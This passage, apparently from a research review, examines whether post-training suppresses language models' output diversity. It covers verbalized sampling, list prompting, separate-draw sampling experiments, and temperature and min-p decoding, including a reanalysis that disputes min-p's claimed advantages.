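| VS after reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 57.4 |
| VS over several turns | 23.2 | 36.0 | 62.8 | 66.4 | 59.0 |

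Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct prompting. Most of the gain came from asking for several responses at once. Asking for a plain list of responses achieved 66% of the gain on poems, 59% on stories and 89% on jokes.

The extra variety is easy to see in the examples. When prompted directly for a story that begins "Without a goodbye," the model wrote three stories about a woman named Elara who disappears from her partner's home. With VS, it wrote one about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, one about the last star going out, and one about a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song. VS is less reliable for jokes, such as one in which Snow White leaves her prince because he was "always taking her for Grunted".

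Human ratings mostly agree with the automatic scores. For each kind of writing, 30 annotators rated 90 pairs of responses on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | Direct prompting | List prompting | VS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list was nearly as good as VS. For stories, the list raised the automatic score by a third but made almost no difference to human ratings. Those ratings are therefore the study's best evidence that VS adds something beyond a plain list.

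VS reduced average quality only slightly. Scores fell by about one point on poems and three on stories, and the average joke scores for all the methods were between 81.7 and 84.2. Some models lost more than the average on stories. VS lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score from 50.1 to 43.4 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 43.8 to 37.8, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no noticeable loss.

Zhang and colleagues also report that larger models benefit more, with diversity gains 1.5 to 2 times those of smaller models. They compared GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on poems. Their detailed results give only weak support for a general trend:

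| Diversity gain from VS over direct prompting | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.4 | 10.4 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.6 | 10.2 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 12.4 | 37.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.8 | 11.2 | 36.8 |

With the standard VS prompt, the larger model gained more in only one of the six comparisons. The version with reasoning helped both larger models more on poems, but not on stories. The quality trend is more plausible, since the larger models lost less quality on poems and sometimes improved with the more elaborate variants.

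Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the variety was useful. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 maths problems with each method, and the researchers fine-tuned three small models on the results. The models' average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8% without this training, 30.6% after training on problems from direct prompting, 34.3% with list prompting and 36.1% with VS. Random noise in the problems is unlikely to have produced that improvement, but useful variety in maths problems doesn't guarantee good variety in poems.

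### The same test after each training stage

Zhang and colleagues ran the poem test on Tulu 3 70B after different stages of post-training to find out how much of the lost diversity verbalized sampling can restore. The base model's diversity was 45.4.

| | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 20.8 | 10.8 |
| VS | about 30 | about 30 |

With direct prompting, diversity fell by more than half at SFT, and DPO then halved what remained. With verbalized sampling (VS), diversity stayed at about 30 across the stages, including the final one, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. After DPO, VS kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for direct prompting.

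This is the best evidence so far that preference optimization suppresses variety without destroying it. DPO made the model much more repetitive when asked for one poem, but when asked for several poems with their probabilities, the model could still produce a set about as varied as before. If DPO had erased the other poems from the weights, changing the request shouldn't have helped. The result also fits the theory that preference optimization changes the distribution for each prompt separately.

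The remaining gap arose before preference optimization, since VS was already about 15 points below the base model after SFT. VS recovered a little over half of the 34.6 points that direct prompting lost between the base model and DPO. The higher figure, two thirds of the base model's diversity, also counts the diversity that direct prompting retained.

SFT may not have destroyed the missing third. Some of the base model's extra diversity may be off-topic text, and the comparison includes no quality scores to check this. A better prompt might also recover more, since the models in the main experiment wrote more diverse poems, on average, when they reasoned before using VS.

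The flat line at 30 also has other possible explanations. The diversity of five poems given in one answer, all with the same opening, may depend more on that format than on the training stage. DPO could also have removed some poems while making the model better at following a request for different ones, so that the two effects cancelled. Comparing the VS score with the base model's score would overstate how much diversity the aligned model kept if the list format itself raises diversity, because the VS score comes from lists and the base model's score comes from separate continuations.

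*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) gives another reason to think that VS doesn't recover all of the base model's diversity. When its method put some of the base model's layers back into a post-trained model, VS produced a wider range of correct answers to open-ended questions than with the post-trained model alone. But the extra answers depended on the base model's weights, so they aren't evidence of what the post-trained model had kept.

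### Do the probabilities matter?

If asking for a plain list works as well as verbalized sampling (VS), the evidence for suppression is just as good, but the explanation based on distributions is less convincing. The two methods are sometimes close in Zhang and colleagues' results. On poems, plain lists did slightly better than VS for two of the nine models in their detailed results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, 100 responses from direct prompting covered 10% of the correct answers on average. List prompting covered 64% and VS 67%, and 96% of the responses were correct with both methods.

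Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared prompts as a side experiment in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, a study of which of several models to use for a given question. They used NoveltyBench, a benchmark of requests with many acceptable answers. Their measure adds up the quality scores of all the different answers and divides by the highest possible total, so a high score requires answers that are both varied and good. They asked for "all possible" answers instead of five, and repeated the request until they had enough. They also tried putting the instruction in the user's message and in the system prompt, which sets general instructions for the conversation.

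| | List, 50 answers | VS, 50 answers | List, 200 answers | VS, 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, user's message | 10.0% | 9.2% | 26.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama 8B, system prompt | 8.9% | 9.1% | 24.6% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o, user's message | 11.0% | 8.7% | 24.8% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 7.3% | 7.3% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that verbalized sampling (VS) performs about as well as a plain list request, or worse. That is true of the best version of each prompt. But Zhang and colleagues designed VS as a system prompt, and there it performed as well as the list request or slightly better. For GPT-4o, moving the list request from the system prompt to the user's message made far more difference than adding probabilities did. Both models are also old now, and asking for all possible answers isn't quite the method that Zhang and colleagues tested.

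Tests on more recent models also support plain lists. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They counted only responses whose quality was above 95% of the average for direct prompting. List prompting often did better than all the earlier methods tested, including VS.

They suggest two reasons why their results differ from those of Zhang and colleagues. They tuned the length of the lists, and they collected up to 512 responses per prompt, where earlier studies had used roughly 8 to 32. This explanation is sensible, because with only five responses per list, a request for probabilities may push the model away from the most obvious five, while a longer list includes less obvious responses anyway.

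Two other studies from 2026 also found VS diverse, but their quality scores were less favorable to it than the original averages. In *Creative Priming* (2026), VS gave more diverse responses than the study's own method on all four commercial models tested. But an automatic judge scored VS responses below those from direct prompting for both GPT models, with 83.2 against 90.6 for GPT-5-nano and 85.2 against 89.7 for GPT-5.4. *PRISM* (2026), unrelated to the set of contested questions of the same name, compared VS with a model trained to write more diversely. On stories, VS scored at most 1.8 points higher than that model for diversity and 5 to 8 points lower for quality. Because that model was specially trained, the gap doesn't measure how much quality an ordinary model loses with VS.

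These losses matter to anyone choosing a method, but less for deciding whether variety is suppressed, since a score of 85 instead of 90 hardly makes a response unusable. Geng and colleagues' quality threshold is more relevant to that question because it excludes the worse responses before any measurement.

*Creative Priming* also combined VS with its own method, in which a separate generator writes eight different "primers" for each prompt and the model receives one with each request. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the combination scored more than twice as high as VS alone on one measure that combines diversity and quality. Some of the ideas could come from the primers, so the result is little evidence of the variety Sonnet has by itself, though the combination may be a good way to get varied text.

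Lists have a quality problem of their own. When Liu and colleagues chose among 18 open models at random for each question, the results for 50 answers were as follows:

| Request | Different answers out of 50 | Average quality (1 to 10) | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two answers | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| All answers | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Quality also fell from the start of a list to the end, and on another set of prompts the answers in the longest lists were about a third as long as single answers. A model can easily suggest 20 titles for a memoir in one response, but if it had to write 20 complete stories, some would probably shrink to summaries. Geng and colleagues likewise found that list prompting works well for short chat answers and poorly for creative writing.

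### Answers written in sight of each other

The main objection to all these experiments is that the answers in a list aren't independent. Once a model has told the police-report joke, that joke is in its context and makes a different one more likely to follow. A varied list therefore doesn't show that 30 people who each ask for one joke would get varied jokes.

In the four-joke example from the theory section, the model aligned with a fairly weak KL penalty told the latte joke about once in 12,500 draws. If those were the only four jokes and someone asked that model for four different ones, every list would have to include the latte joke. The list would make the four jokes look equally likely, but a request for a single joke would still almost always produce the one about the mugging.

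So VS and list prompting don't repair the distribution that direct prompting samples from. If everyone used VS and took the first joke on the list, they might still all get the same one. But the objection is much weaker against the claim that the variety is suppressed, because the earlier jokes in the list come from the model, not from an experimenter. Even if the latte joke appears because the model was avoiding the jokes it usually tells, the model could still write it.

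The objection does raise the question of how much variety there is in total. A model with one varied list of five poems could look quite diverse in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Suppose all six requests returned the same five poems. Only 75 of the 435 pairs among the 30 responses would consist of a poem and its copy, so the mean pairwise distance, which has the weakness described earlier, would still be 83% of its value within a single list.

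Their word-overlap scores rule out that extreme case for at least some models. Two identical texts score 100, so six identical lists of five poems would average at least 17 over all pairs, even if the five poems shared no words. With VS, the poems by DeepSeek R1 and o3 averaged below 14. But GPT-4.1's jokes averaged 18.7, so there could still be a lot of repetition between its lists.

Liu and colleagues' counts allow a rough estimate of that repetition in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an average of 7.2 answers per list, and a collection of 50 answers contained 24.2 different ones. If the first list had no repeats, the other 43 or so answers added 17 new ones, so about 40% of them were new. The same calculation gives 46% for GPT-5.4. These figures are approximate because the lists varied in length and the classifier that grouped the answers made mistakes. More than half of the answers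 in the later lists were repeats, but the models were clearly not repeating one fixed list, which would have produced only about seven different answers.

Geng and colleagues explain why answers vary more within a list than between separate lists. Within a list, a model can produce variety by following the instruction to write something different. It can't see its earlier lists when it starts a new one, so variety between lists has to come from random choices of tokens, and post-training often leaves little randomness there. When they removed that randomness by always taking the most likely token, list methods became much less diverse. This was bound to happen, because the same prompt then gives the same list every time. The result confirms that variety between lists comes from random token choices, but it doesn't measure how different the lists are under normal settings.

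Their own method avoids the problem by taking its randomness from outside the model. For a story about a dog, the model first decides which choices will shape the story, such as the setting and the dog's role. It lists several settings, and a random number generator picks one. It then lists roles that would suit that setting, and the generator picks again. After repeating this for any remaining choices, the model writes a single story that follows them all. Neither the prompt nor the random numbers contain story ideas, so everything in the story comes from the aligned model.

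Each run produces one response, and the model doesn't see the responses from other runs. With 256 responses per chat prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 7.1 times the diversity of direct prompting, counting only responses that passed the quality threshold. About 55 of these responses covered as many distinct kinds of answer as 256 from list prompting. On three open models, the method without token randomness often produced more diversity than the other methods did with token randomness. When Opus 4.8 was asked to choose at random from its own options without the generator, diversity on chat prompts fell by half.

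This largely answers the objection. Separate responses from an aligned model can vary a great deal, at nearly the usual quality, if something other than the model makes the random choices. A good part of the apparent loss of variety in these models comes from their inability to choose evenly among options they can easily list. The experiment didn't compare the models with their base versions, so it doesn't show what share of the original variety this method recovers.

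### Old variety or new variety

Zhang and colleagues describe VS as restoring the diversity that a model learned in pre-training. Geng and colleagues' results suggest that the variety may instead come from skill at following instructions, which post-training improves. Across five Qwen 3.5 models with 2 to 35 billion parameters, their method gave more diverse results in models that followed instructions better. With direct prompting, by contrast, stories from the 2-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models were about equally diverse before the researchers applied the quality threshold.

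On this view, an aligned model asked for five different bear stories may work out what would count as different and write that, even if the base model rarely wrote anything similar. Such stories still count as suppressed variety, but they wouldn't be left over from before post-training. They might even be easier to get after post-training than before.

The strongest evidence that VS recovers the pre-training distribution comes from factual lists. For questions such as naming a US state, Zhang and colleagues compared the frequency of each answer in the models' responses with its frequency in RedPajama, a public collection of pre-training text. The KL divergence between the two fell from 14.4 with direct prompting to 3.5 with VS. Asking for a plain list reduced it to 4.3, so most of the improvement probably came from naming more of the correct answers and only a little from getting their proportions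 right.

Stories have no such reference to compare against. In one verbalized sampling story, the bear is Bernard, a tax accountant who commutes through Seattle in an SUV with extra-large seats, while direct prompts repeatedly produced stories about an old bear walking through a forest. The Bernard story is good evidence that the aligned model can write about other bears. It is unclear whether the base model would have written this story, and a diversity score can't show whether it would.

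## Tests of whether models can sample the distributions they describe

For simple requests, such as naming a US state or flipping a coin, researchers have a distribution to compare with, so they can test a model's ability to describe it separately from its ability to sample from it. They test the first by asking the model to list the possible answers with their probabilities, and the second by asking for a single answer in many separate conversations and counting the results. Story requests lack such a reference distribution because nobody knows how often a base model would write about a particular character.

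If a model describes a distribution accurately but gives nearly the same answer each time it is sampled, its weights must still contain information about the other answers. A program could pick answers at random using the probabilities in the description, which would produce variety without any further training. By the definition used here, that variety is suppressed.

The argument fails if the prompt supplies the distribution. In many of these tests, the prompt is an instruction to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. A model that then describes a 70/30 split may only be repeating the prompt, so its description isn't evidence of what it kept from pre-training.

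### Distributions the model has to recall

When Zhang and colleagues asked directly for a US state, the answer was California 95% of the time, Texas 4.8% and Ohio 0.2%. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet list states with probabilities and averaged ten trials. The result was close to the frequency of the state names in RedPajama, with a KL divergence of 0.12. That corresponds to an average ratio of about 1.13 between the two probabilities for a state, although overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. (The KL divergence of 3.5 in the previous section isn't comparable, because it came from counting the answers of several models.)

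Name frequencies in RedPajama are only a stand-in for a base model's answers. Claude's training data isn't public, and a name's frequency in a corpus can differ from its probability as an answer. For example, Washington is the third most frequent state name in RedPajama, ahead of Texas, presumably because the count includes mentions of the capital and the president. Claude may also have estimated the probabilities from general knowledge, for instance by assigning higher probabilities to populous states. In that case, its description would show that it can still produce all the states, but not that it kept the base model's distribution.

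*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models' descriptions and separate answers with human data on nine tasks from economic games and a personality survey. For the separate answers, each model predicted one person's choice at a time, and the researchers pooled the predictions. For the description, the model gave the whole population's distribution at once. The table shows how far the answers would have to move on average to match the human distribution, so lower is better. Game moves run from 0 to 100 and survey answers from 1 to 5.

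| Model | First move in a game: separate answers | First move: description | Missing survey answer: separate answers | Missing survey answer: description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

On the first move in a game, all 13 general-purpose models did better with a description. In one game, where a player decides how much money to share with a stranger, all nine commercial models had exactly the same error, most likely because each gave the same answer nearly every time.

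In the task of filling in a missing survey answer, 12 of the 13 models did better with separate answers. This is probably because each prompt included the person's other 49 answers, so the prompts varied. In the game task, the prompt contained nothing about the player, so any variety had to come from the model.

Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on human choices in psychology experiments, shows the opposite pattern, sampling fairly well from distributions that it describes badly. Its separate answers had 93% of the spread of human answers, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general-purpose models, but its descriptions were the worst of all the models tested. Across all the models, though, the two abilities tended to go together, with a rank correlation of 0.51.

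Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar gap for opinions. They used 100 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, each with five possible answers. GPT-4o either described the public's answers in one response or answered as 100 different people, each with a given age, race, sex, education, income and party. The researchers measured error by the TV distance, short for total variation. If answer $i$ has probability $a_i$ according to the model and $b_i$ according to the survey, the distance is

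$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |a_i - b_i|$$

Turning one distribution into the other would require moving 22% of the probability for the descriptions and 46% for the pooled answers. Choosing people who matched the actual respondents to each question didn't help. When the researchers repeated 100 combinations of person and question 50 times each, 57 combinations produced the same answer every time.

Since the prompts contained no survey results, GPT-4o must have had information about public opinion that its separate answers didn't reflect. But with an error of 0.22, the descriptions preserve the distribution only roughly.

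Some of the missing variety also came back when Jang and colleagues varied the prompt without asking for a distribution. Each call used a random combination of answer order, question wording and position of the description of the person, and the error fell from 0.46 to 0.36. In Qwen3-8B, the pooled answers were closer to the model's own description (a TV distance of 0.29) than to an even spread (0.36). This is modest evidence that the changes released variety the model already had, rather than merely evening out the answers, as shuffling would do for a model that always picks the first option.

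### Drawing from a distribution in the prompt

Jang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o simple distributions to follow. When they asked for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, all 200 separate answers were A. When they swapped the probabilities, all 200 were B, now the more probable answer.

Random variation in the samples can't explain this. By default, GPT-4o gave A about 665 times the probability of B. Telling the model to answer B 30% of the time made B even less likely, raising the ratio to about 2.5 million.

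Over five such distributions, the average error was 0.52. Seven changes to the prompt, including a warning about the bias and a set of examples in the right proportions, got it no lower than 0.43. One of the seven gave the model a correct procedure, which was to choose a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it was below 0.7. But GPT-4o's "random" numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it answered A every time.

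Asking for 20 answers in one list reduced the error to 0.03, as did asking for the probabilities and having a program do the drawing. But the answers in a list were not independent draws. Across ten lists for the same distribution, they came in nearly the same order, and coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. Asking for a list of one answer was about as inaccurate as an ordinary request. GPT-4o apparently chooses the answers in a list to fit the right proportions, which it can do only when the earlier answers are in its context. A varied list is therefore poor evidence that separate answers will vary, which is the objection to list prompting in the previous section.

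Newer models have the same problem to different degrees. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 in all 200 calls. GPT-5.4's most common answer, 73, appeared in only 11% of calls. When giving one answer at a time, GPT-5.4 was still far from the target on most of the five distributions, but it matched all five exactly when giving answers in lists.

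### Base models and the effect of post-training

To find out whether post-training causes the failure, Jang and colleagues compared three small models with their base versions on five distributions. The table gives the average TV distance from the target.

| Model | Base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

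The base models weren't good samplers either. All three failed on both of the uneven five-option distributions, so post-training weakened an ability that was already poor. Further pre-training did not have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, mostly code, had an error of 0.17.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the base models saw three worked examples before each question and the post-trained models didn't. Jang and colleagues therefore kept the prompt fixed and moved Qwen2.5's weights step by step from the base version to the post-trained one. The error still rose from 0.20 to 0.46, about three quarters of the increase in the table.

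OLMo 2 could be tested after each stage of post-training. The error was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. SFT and DPO each account for a little over 40% of the total rise, a more even split than in Olmo 3's stories, where SFT caused most of the narrowing. As with Olmo 3, the figures don't show what DPO would do alone. Preference optimization can't be the only cause, though, because Mistral's developers describe their post-training as SFT without RLHF.

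Post-training made the Llama model worse at sampling from a distribution in separate draws, but not at laying one out in a list. When the models wrote lists of 20 answers, the average error was 0.08 for the base model and 0.06 for the post-trained one. But the prompt stated the proportions, so the test measured the skill of reproducing a given distribution, not the model's memory of its pre-training data. A more relevant test would have a base model name US states in separate draws and then check whether its aligned version can describe the same distribution.

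### Training a model to draw correctly

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tried to fix the failure by training. Their main model, the small Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, gave heads a probability of 0.678 when the prompt described a coin that lands on heads with probability 0.005.

This error is too much variety rather than mode collapse, since a model that always answered "tails" would have been almost exactly right. The model's answers were also much too spread out on the hardest targets from two common families of distributions over whole numbers, the binomial and the Poisson, typically with 7 to 15 times the correct standard deviation. Failing to follow a stated distribution is thus a different fault from lacking variety. When the researchers trained the model to give valid but more varied answers, without regard to the target, its error increased.

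They tested training-free fixes on 100 distributions from five families. Their error measure subtracts the deviation that a perfect sampler would show by chance. The best fix, which used the right answer to set a separate temperature for each distribution, removed only 19% of the error.

Verbalized sampling (VS) removed at most 12%, and only when ten lists were pooled. With one list per distribution, the program often couldn't parse the model's output, and even the lists it could parse had a typical TV distance of 0.71 from the target. Yet in another test, the same model correctly gave the distribution's name and parameters at least 90% of the time for five of six families. Identifying a distribution is evidently easier than working out the probability of each outcome. The VS result is weak evidence against VS in general, because the test covered only this very small model and Zhang and colleagues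 used much larger ones.

The training used reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model produced 64 separate answers, and each answer $x$ received the reward

$$2\,(q(x) - \hat{p}(x))$$

where $q(x)$ is the target probability and $\hat{p}(x)$ is the share of the other 63 answers that were the same. Suppose 41 of the 64 answers for the biased coin are heads. Each heads answer then gets $2(0.005 - 40/63)$, or about −1.26, and each tails answer gets about +1.29. The model learns to answer "heads" less often, and the reward shrinks as the shares approach the target.

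After about one GPU-hour of training, the probability of heads for the biased coin had dropped from 0.678 to 0.041, still eight times too high. Training removed 79% of the error on the distributions it used, excluding one family on which it did even better. It removed 67% of the error on the same families with new parameters and 36% on the five new families, where the best fix without training had removed 19%. The model's score on a general-knowledge test barely changed.

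Arabi and colleagues trained language models on opinion surveys and, in separate runs, on drawing coloured balls from an urn. Each run took about two and a half GPU-hours. The training removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of both kinds, and 61% to 72% on a book-preference task that wasn't in the training data. The general-knowledge score fell by two points.

Because this is new training, it can't show that the original model's variety was merely suppressed. All the models compared were also instruction-tuned, so it is unclear whether the training restored an ability or created one. A further test is more informative about what the model already contained, because its prompts omitted the probabilities and the model had to infer them from the contents of the urn or the respondent's country. Training still reduced the error by 56% to 69%. None of the opinion questions in the test had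 appeared in training, so the model was probably making better use of information it already had, although a general shift towards more even answers could explain part of the gain.

### From coins to stories

Researchers can check a model's stated probabilities for states and coin flips, which have a short, complete list of possible answers, but not for stories and jokes, which have no such list. In the coffee example at the start, the model gave the latte joke a probability of 0.15 and the cold-brew joke 0.07. It left out the police-report joke, which direct prompting had produced all five times. Those probabilities clearly don't describe the aligned model's behaviour. They might describe the base model's, but that is a guess without a count of the base model's coffee jokes. VS can make stories and jokes more varied even if the probabilities are wrong.

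Jang and colleagues come somewhat closer to open-ended writing with five questions that have no fixed options, such as a person's occupation or the country's most important problem. They asked four models each question 200 times, either in the same words or in a randomly chosen paraphrase. Paraphrasing increased the effective number of different answers by a factor of about 2.7 on average, while changing only the spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. The gain was largest where the fixed wording had produced the most repetitive answers, which suggests that the answers a model favours depend on the wording. A writer could therefore rephrase a request instead of repeating it to get more variety, but an occupation is only one or two words, and paraphrasing may not have the same effect on whole plots.

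If the task is to name a US state, a list of options already contains the answer, but a list of story premises still leaves the model with a story to write. In Geng and colleagues' method, the model writes the story after a random number generator picks one of its ideas. GPT-4o's low error on stated distributions also depended on a program, which sampled from the probabilities the model supplied. For this approach to work in creative writing, the model doesn't need accurate probabilities, but it does need to list good options and write well about whichever one the generator picks.

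## Sampling experiments: temperature and min-p

The methods so far changed the request. Someone who uses a model directly or through a developer interface can also keep the same request but change how the program draws tokens. If an aligned model still gives the latte joke a small probability, more randomness should make it appear more often. Adding randomness is easy to try, but it recovers less variety than one might expect.

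### What temperature does

For every possible next token, a model computes a score called a logit. The program exponentiates the logits and rescales them so that they sum to 1. Temperature $T$ divides every logit before this step, which amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u} p(u)^{1/T}}$$

The sum covers the whole vocabulary. Temperature changes the probabilities of tokens but not their ranking. At $T = 2$, for example, each probability becomes its square root before rescaling, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25.

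In theory, typicality bias raises the probabilities of equally good responses to the power γ. Sampling at a temperature of γ would exactly reverse this if temperature applied to whole responses, but it applies to one token at a time.

### Two openings and eleven stories

Suppose a base model begins a story with opening A 90% of the time and opening B 10% of the time. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, and only one can follow B. The model can therefore tell ten stories with a probability of 0.09 each and one with 0.10. If γ is 2, preference optimization squares these numbers and rescales them:

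$$P(B) = \frac{0.10^2}{0.10^2 + 10 \times 0.09^2} = \frac{0.0100}{0.0910} \approx 0.11$$

Sampling from this model at temperature 2 replaces the first token's probabilities, 0.89 for A and 0.11 for B, with their square roots, 0.94 and 0.33, rescaled to sum to 1. This raises B's probability to 0.26. The ten endings after A remain equally likely.

| | Opening A | Opening B | Each story that begins with A |
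|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| After squaring whole stories | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.089 |
| Then sampling at temperature 2 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.074 |

The base model produced all eleven stories about equally often. B is now more than three times as likely as any other story, so changing the temperature has moved the model further from the base model's distribution.

This happens because squaring ten small probabilities reduces their total more than squaring a single probability equal to that total. Having many endings therefore cancelled nearly all of opening A's advantage. The first token's probabilities don't show this effect, so temperature changes A's 0.89 exactly as it would if A had a single ending.

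Restoring B's original 10% would require a temperature of about 0.95, which is lower than the normal setting. In the four-joke example from the theory section, the right temperature would be 6.7 if the jokes differed in only one token. A real story would need a different temperature at each token, and calculating each one would require the probabilities of all possible continuations. In Arabi and colleagues' tests, setting a separate temperature for each distribution left most of the error, even for simple distributions such as coin flips.

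### What else a high temperature lets in

A larger problem is that temperature raises the probability of unlikely tokens whether or not they make sense. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a sentence about rainbows that stops just before the word "light". At temperature 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At temperature 3, "light" falls to 34.4% and "sunlight" rises to 8.1%. The six tokens listed in the paper cover about 99.9% of the probability at temperature 1 but only 54% at temperature 3, so thousands of much worse candidates that shared roughly 0.1% now share 46%.

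*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with two measures. Precision is the share of a model's output that is plausible under a reference distribution, such as human writing. Recall is the share of the reference distribution that the model's output covers. A model that produces random strings has high entropy but poor recall, because people don't write such strings.

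They prove that, for texts of $L$ tokens, a quantity proportional to

$$\frac{|S|}{V^{L}}\, e^{ZL/T}$$

limits both measures. Here $|S|$ is the number of acceptable texts, $V$ the size of the vocabulary and $Z$ the largest gap between two logits. As the temperature rises, the exponential approaches 1, and what remains is the share of acceptable texts among all possible strings, which is practically zero. At ordinary temperatures the limit is usually above 1 and excludes nothing, so their worked case is more informative.

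In that case, the model matches the reference distribution at every position except two: one where it gives some good tokens too little probability, and one where it gives bad tokens a little probability. Raising the temperature improves the first position but makes the second worse. Precision keeps falling as the temperature rises, while recall typically rises to a peak and then drops below its value at temperature 1.

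Raising the temperature can quickly shift probability to bad tokens. In Verine and colleagues' example, 20 of 100 tokens are acceptable and the other 80 share a probability of 15%. At temperature 2, the bad tokens' share rises to 46%. If the vocabulary had 100,000 tokens, with 20 acceptable and the same 15% spread evenly over the rest, their share would rise to 97%. Real models don't spread probability that evenly over bad tokens, but a story is hundreds of tokens long, and even a 1% chance of a bad token at each step would leave only 13% of 200-token stories without one.

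None of this depends on post-training. Verine and colleagues analyse models trained to imitate text, and recommend training for coverage first, then lowering the temperature if the output quality is too low. A model can therefore respond badly to high temperatures even if preference optimization has removed nothing from it.

### How min-p works

If high temperatures fail because they let in bad tokens, the obvious repair is to remove those tokens before drawing. Two older methods do this with a fixed rule. Top-k sampling keeps a set number of the most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 90%. Nguyen and colleagues proposed min-p, which makes the cut depend on the most probable token. With a fraction $f$, it keeps a token only if

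$$p(v) \ge f \times p_{\max}$$

At a fraction of 0.1, a top token with probability 0.5 sets the threshold at 0.05, and every token with at least that probability is kept. A top token with probability 0.95 sets the threshold at 0.095. The other tokens share only 0.05, so none of them can reach the threshold, and the top token is always chosen. The rule suits facts, where one word is right, but it also excludes a good alternative that post-training has pushed close to zero.

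The result depends on whether temperature comes before or after the cut. Nguyen and colleagues describe the standard implementation as applying temperature first, and this makes the cut much more permissive than its name implies. If a token was $r$ times as likely as the top token at temperature 1, it is $r^{1/T}$ times as likely at temperature $T$, so it survives when

$$r \ge f^{\,T}$$

At a fraction of 0.1, min-p keeps a token if its original probability is at least a tenth of the top token's at temperature 1, a hundredth at temperature 2 and a thousandth at temperature 3. In the rainbow sentence at temperature 3, min-p leaves "light" at 80.9% and "sunlight" at 19.1%. Applying min-p before temperature would have left only "light".

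In the four-joke example, when γ was 6.7, the latte joke was about one eleven-thousandth as likely as the police-report joke. If the choice between them depended on a single token, min-p applied after temperature would exclude the latte joke at every temperature below about 4. Applied before temperature, it would exclude the joke at any temperature.

Min-p only removes tokens, so any extra variety has to come from the temperature. What min-p could do is make higher temperatures usable.

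### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claim that it does. They report that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures, on a set of creative-writing prompts as well as exam questions, and that people preferred its output for quality and creativity. Their results for Mistral 7B on grade-school maths show both the benefit and its limits:

| Temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
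|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, accuracy | 36.1% | 27.7% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Min-p, accuracy | 35.2% | 30.9% | 18.4% | 6.2% | 0% |

At temperature 1.5, min-p preserves some of the model's ability while top-p preserves almost none, but even with min-p the model gets only about half as many answers right as at 0.7. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, min-p scores 24.6% at temperature 3 and top-p scores 0.5%, but guessing would score 25%.

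Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the evidence in the original min-p paper and rejected its main claims. Participants in the human study had rated min-p, top-p and plain temperature sampling, but the original paper left out the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the data. It also pooled all the conditions into one statistical test, including a condition with a top-p setting so strict that top-p was bound to do badly.

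Schaeffer and colleagues used the remaining conditions to compare min-p with each rival method on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better at the 5% level in five of these 12 tests, and in one, quality at temperature 3, after correction for the number of tests. They read the participants' written comments as showing that more people preferred plain sampling than min-p.

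This reanalysis refutes the claim that min-p has a consistent, demonstrated advantage, but it doesn't prove that the samplers are equal. Min-p's average was higher in all 12 comparisons, although these overlap heavily because several use the same 53 people's ratings of min-p. The correction is also strict, and the data are compatible with a small benefit from min-p at high temperatures.

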